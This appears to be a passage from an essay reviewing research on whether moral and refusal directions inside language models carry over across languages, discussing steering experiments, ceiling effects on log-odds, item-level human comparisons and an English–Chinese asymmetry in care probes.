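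Xu and colleagues found that English harmfulness directions changed LLaMA2's behaviour in other languages nearly as much as those languages' own directions did. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports a similar result for the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. A direction taken from one language in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests also worked in the others.

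The title now looks too strong. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Directions from English and Belarusian transferred broadly, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language tested, including their own. A direction that represented a concept specific to one language should at least work in that language, so one that fails everywhere is probably weak or badly estimated. Ivanova also found that the angle between two directions only partly predicted whether one could replace the other.

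The steering experiments in *BACH-V* come closer to testing moral judgement than experiments on refusal do. Zhang and colleagues added their value directions while the models read stories, made decisions or read abstract explanations. Steering changed which stories the models judged relevant to a value and which of two actions they chose, but had no clear effect on their judgements of the abstract explanations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may be stable anchors inside the model, or that they lie in regions where steering of this strength has no visible effect.

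The second explanation seems more likely to me on the evidence given, and a simpler version of it may be enough.

They dropped the stories and decisions on which a model was already nearly certain, but almost all the abstract explanations were clear-cut. The same steering can look useless when a model starts out nearly certain. If steering adds 1 to the log-odds of answering "relevant", a model that starts at 50 percent moves to 73 percent, but one that starts at 99.3 percent moves only to 99.7 percent.

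Moral steering across languages has the same problem. If a model is less certain in Swahili than in English, the English direction could appear to have a larger effect in Swahili, and a smaller effect if the model is more certain. The comparison should use cases on which the model is equally undecided in both languages, or measure the change in log-odds.

### Predicting the failures in advance

It is easy to find a cultural explanation for a failure after seeing it. A stronger test is to collect ratings from people in both communities first, and record which items the probe should score differently. For each item i, the researcher computes

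people(i) = Swahili speakers' rating − English speakers' rating

model(i) = score in Swahili − score in English

and correlates the two lists. Suppose people differ by 0, 0, −2 and 2 on four acts, while the model's scores differ by 3, 3, 1 and 5. Every score is three points higher than the human data would suggest, but the correlation is still 1. A uniform offset between the languages can't create or destroy a match, so threshold drift is no longer a rival explanation. The researcher should also check whether sentence length, rare words or translation quality predicts the failures better than the human differences do.

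The prediction has to be about individual items, because overall agreement can hide the wrong pattern. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details to dilemmas about breaking moral rules to stress the consequences, the victim's suffering or a close relationship. They compared 22 models with 132 people, who judged 20 of the scenarios. People became 12 percentage points more willing to break a rule for someone close, 11 points when the suffering was vivid and 8 points when the text spelled out the benefits. Most models responded more to the benefits than to the other details.

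A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change its answers where people changed theirs. GPT-4o-mini matched people on 65 percent of the originals, and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on 35 percent. Yet when the added detail concerned suffering, the changes in OpenHermes's answers correlated more closely with the changes in people's (0.61 against 0.50). With 20 scenarios, a correlation below about 0.44 is hard to distinguish from zero, and most correlations in the study's main comparison fall below that. The study did not compare languages, but a cross-language version would need many more scenarios.

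### The English–Chinese care result

Chinese care probes transfer to English better than English ones transfer to Chinese (δ of about −0.28). This is the most prominent evidence for the difference reading, but researchers have run only part of this sequence of experiments on it. Hu and colleagues trained classifiers within each language that worked about equally well, so a lack of moral information in one language doesn't explain the asymmetry. They also used separate word lists, which partly meets the need for material from both cultures, but no large group of English or Chinese speakers labelled the sentences.

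Hu and colleagues did not report adding an English moral direction to Chinese prompts or the reverse. In the steering experiments they did report, adding the care direction raised the share of completions that GPT-5 judged virtuous from 65 to 92 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 20 percent, so the direction affects what the model writes. The directions were not perfectly specific, since adding the fairness and loyalty directions also raised the probe's reading for authority.

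They also did not report pair accuracy, a same-language baseline or a map fitted on non-moral sentences. They explained the result with *ren* but did not use it to predict beforehand which Chinese texts the English probe would miss.

Some of these tests need no new data. Because the sentences come in virtue–vice pairs, a researcher could apply the English vice-to-virtue direction to the Chinese care pairs and count how often the virtue sentence scores higher. High accuracy would show that the two languages share an axis for good and bad within care. It wouldn't test whether Chinese care is the broader category, so the researcher could also recompute the asymmetry with AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Training the Chinese probe on a random 4,208 of its 11,014 sentences would remove the advantage of having more training data.

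If the asymmetry disappeared at this stage, there would be nothing left to explain with *ren*. If it remained and was larger than the asymmetry between a broad and a narrow list of English care words, it would be worth paying Chinese speakers to mark which texts involve *ren*, and fitting the control map.

### Why the standard of sameness still matters

Suppose all seven tests favour the difference reading. The Swahili probe agrees with Swahili raters on disputed cases, the control map works for everything except morality, and the failures occur where the human data predicted. Suppose also that steering along either language's moral direction changes what the model recommends in that language. Someone who thinks that concepts with different extensions are different concepts will conclude that the model has two moral concepts, but someone who agrees with Hare will say it has one, because both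 directions serve to commend and only the criteria differ.

Researchers with different standards for when two moral concepts are the same can accept every measurement and still disagree, so an eighth test wouldn't settle the matter. The raters and the item-by-item predictions matter most for a standard based on extension, and steering matters most for one based on role. For a standard that compares distances, even the control map matters less than whether the same deeds lie close together in both languages. A researcher who states the standard before running the tests can at least say which result would have counted against the conclusion.
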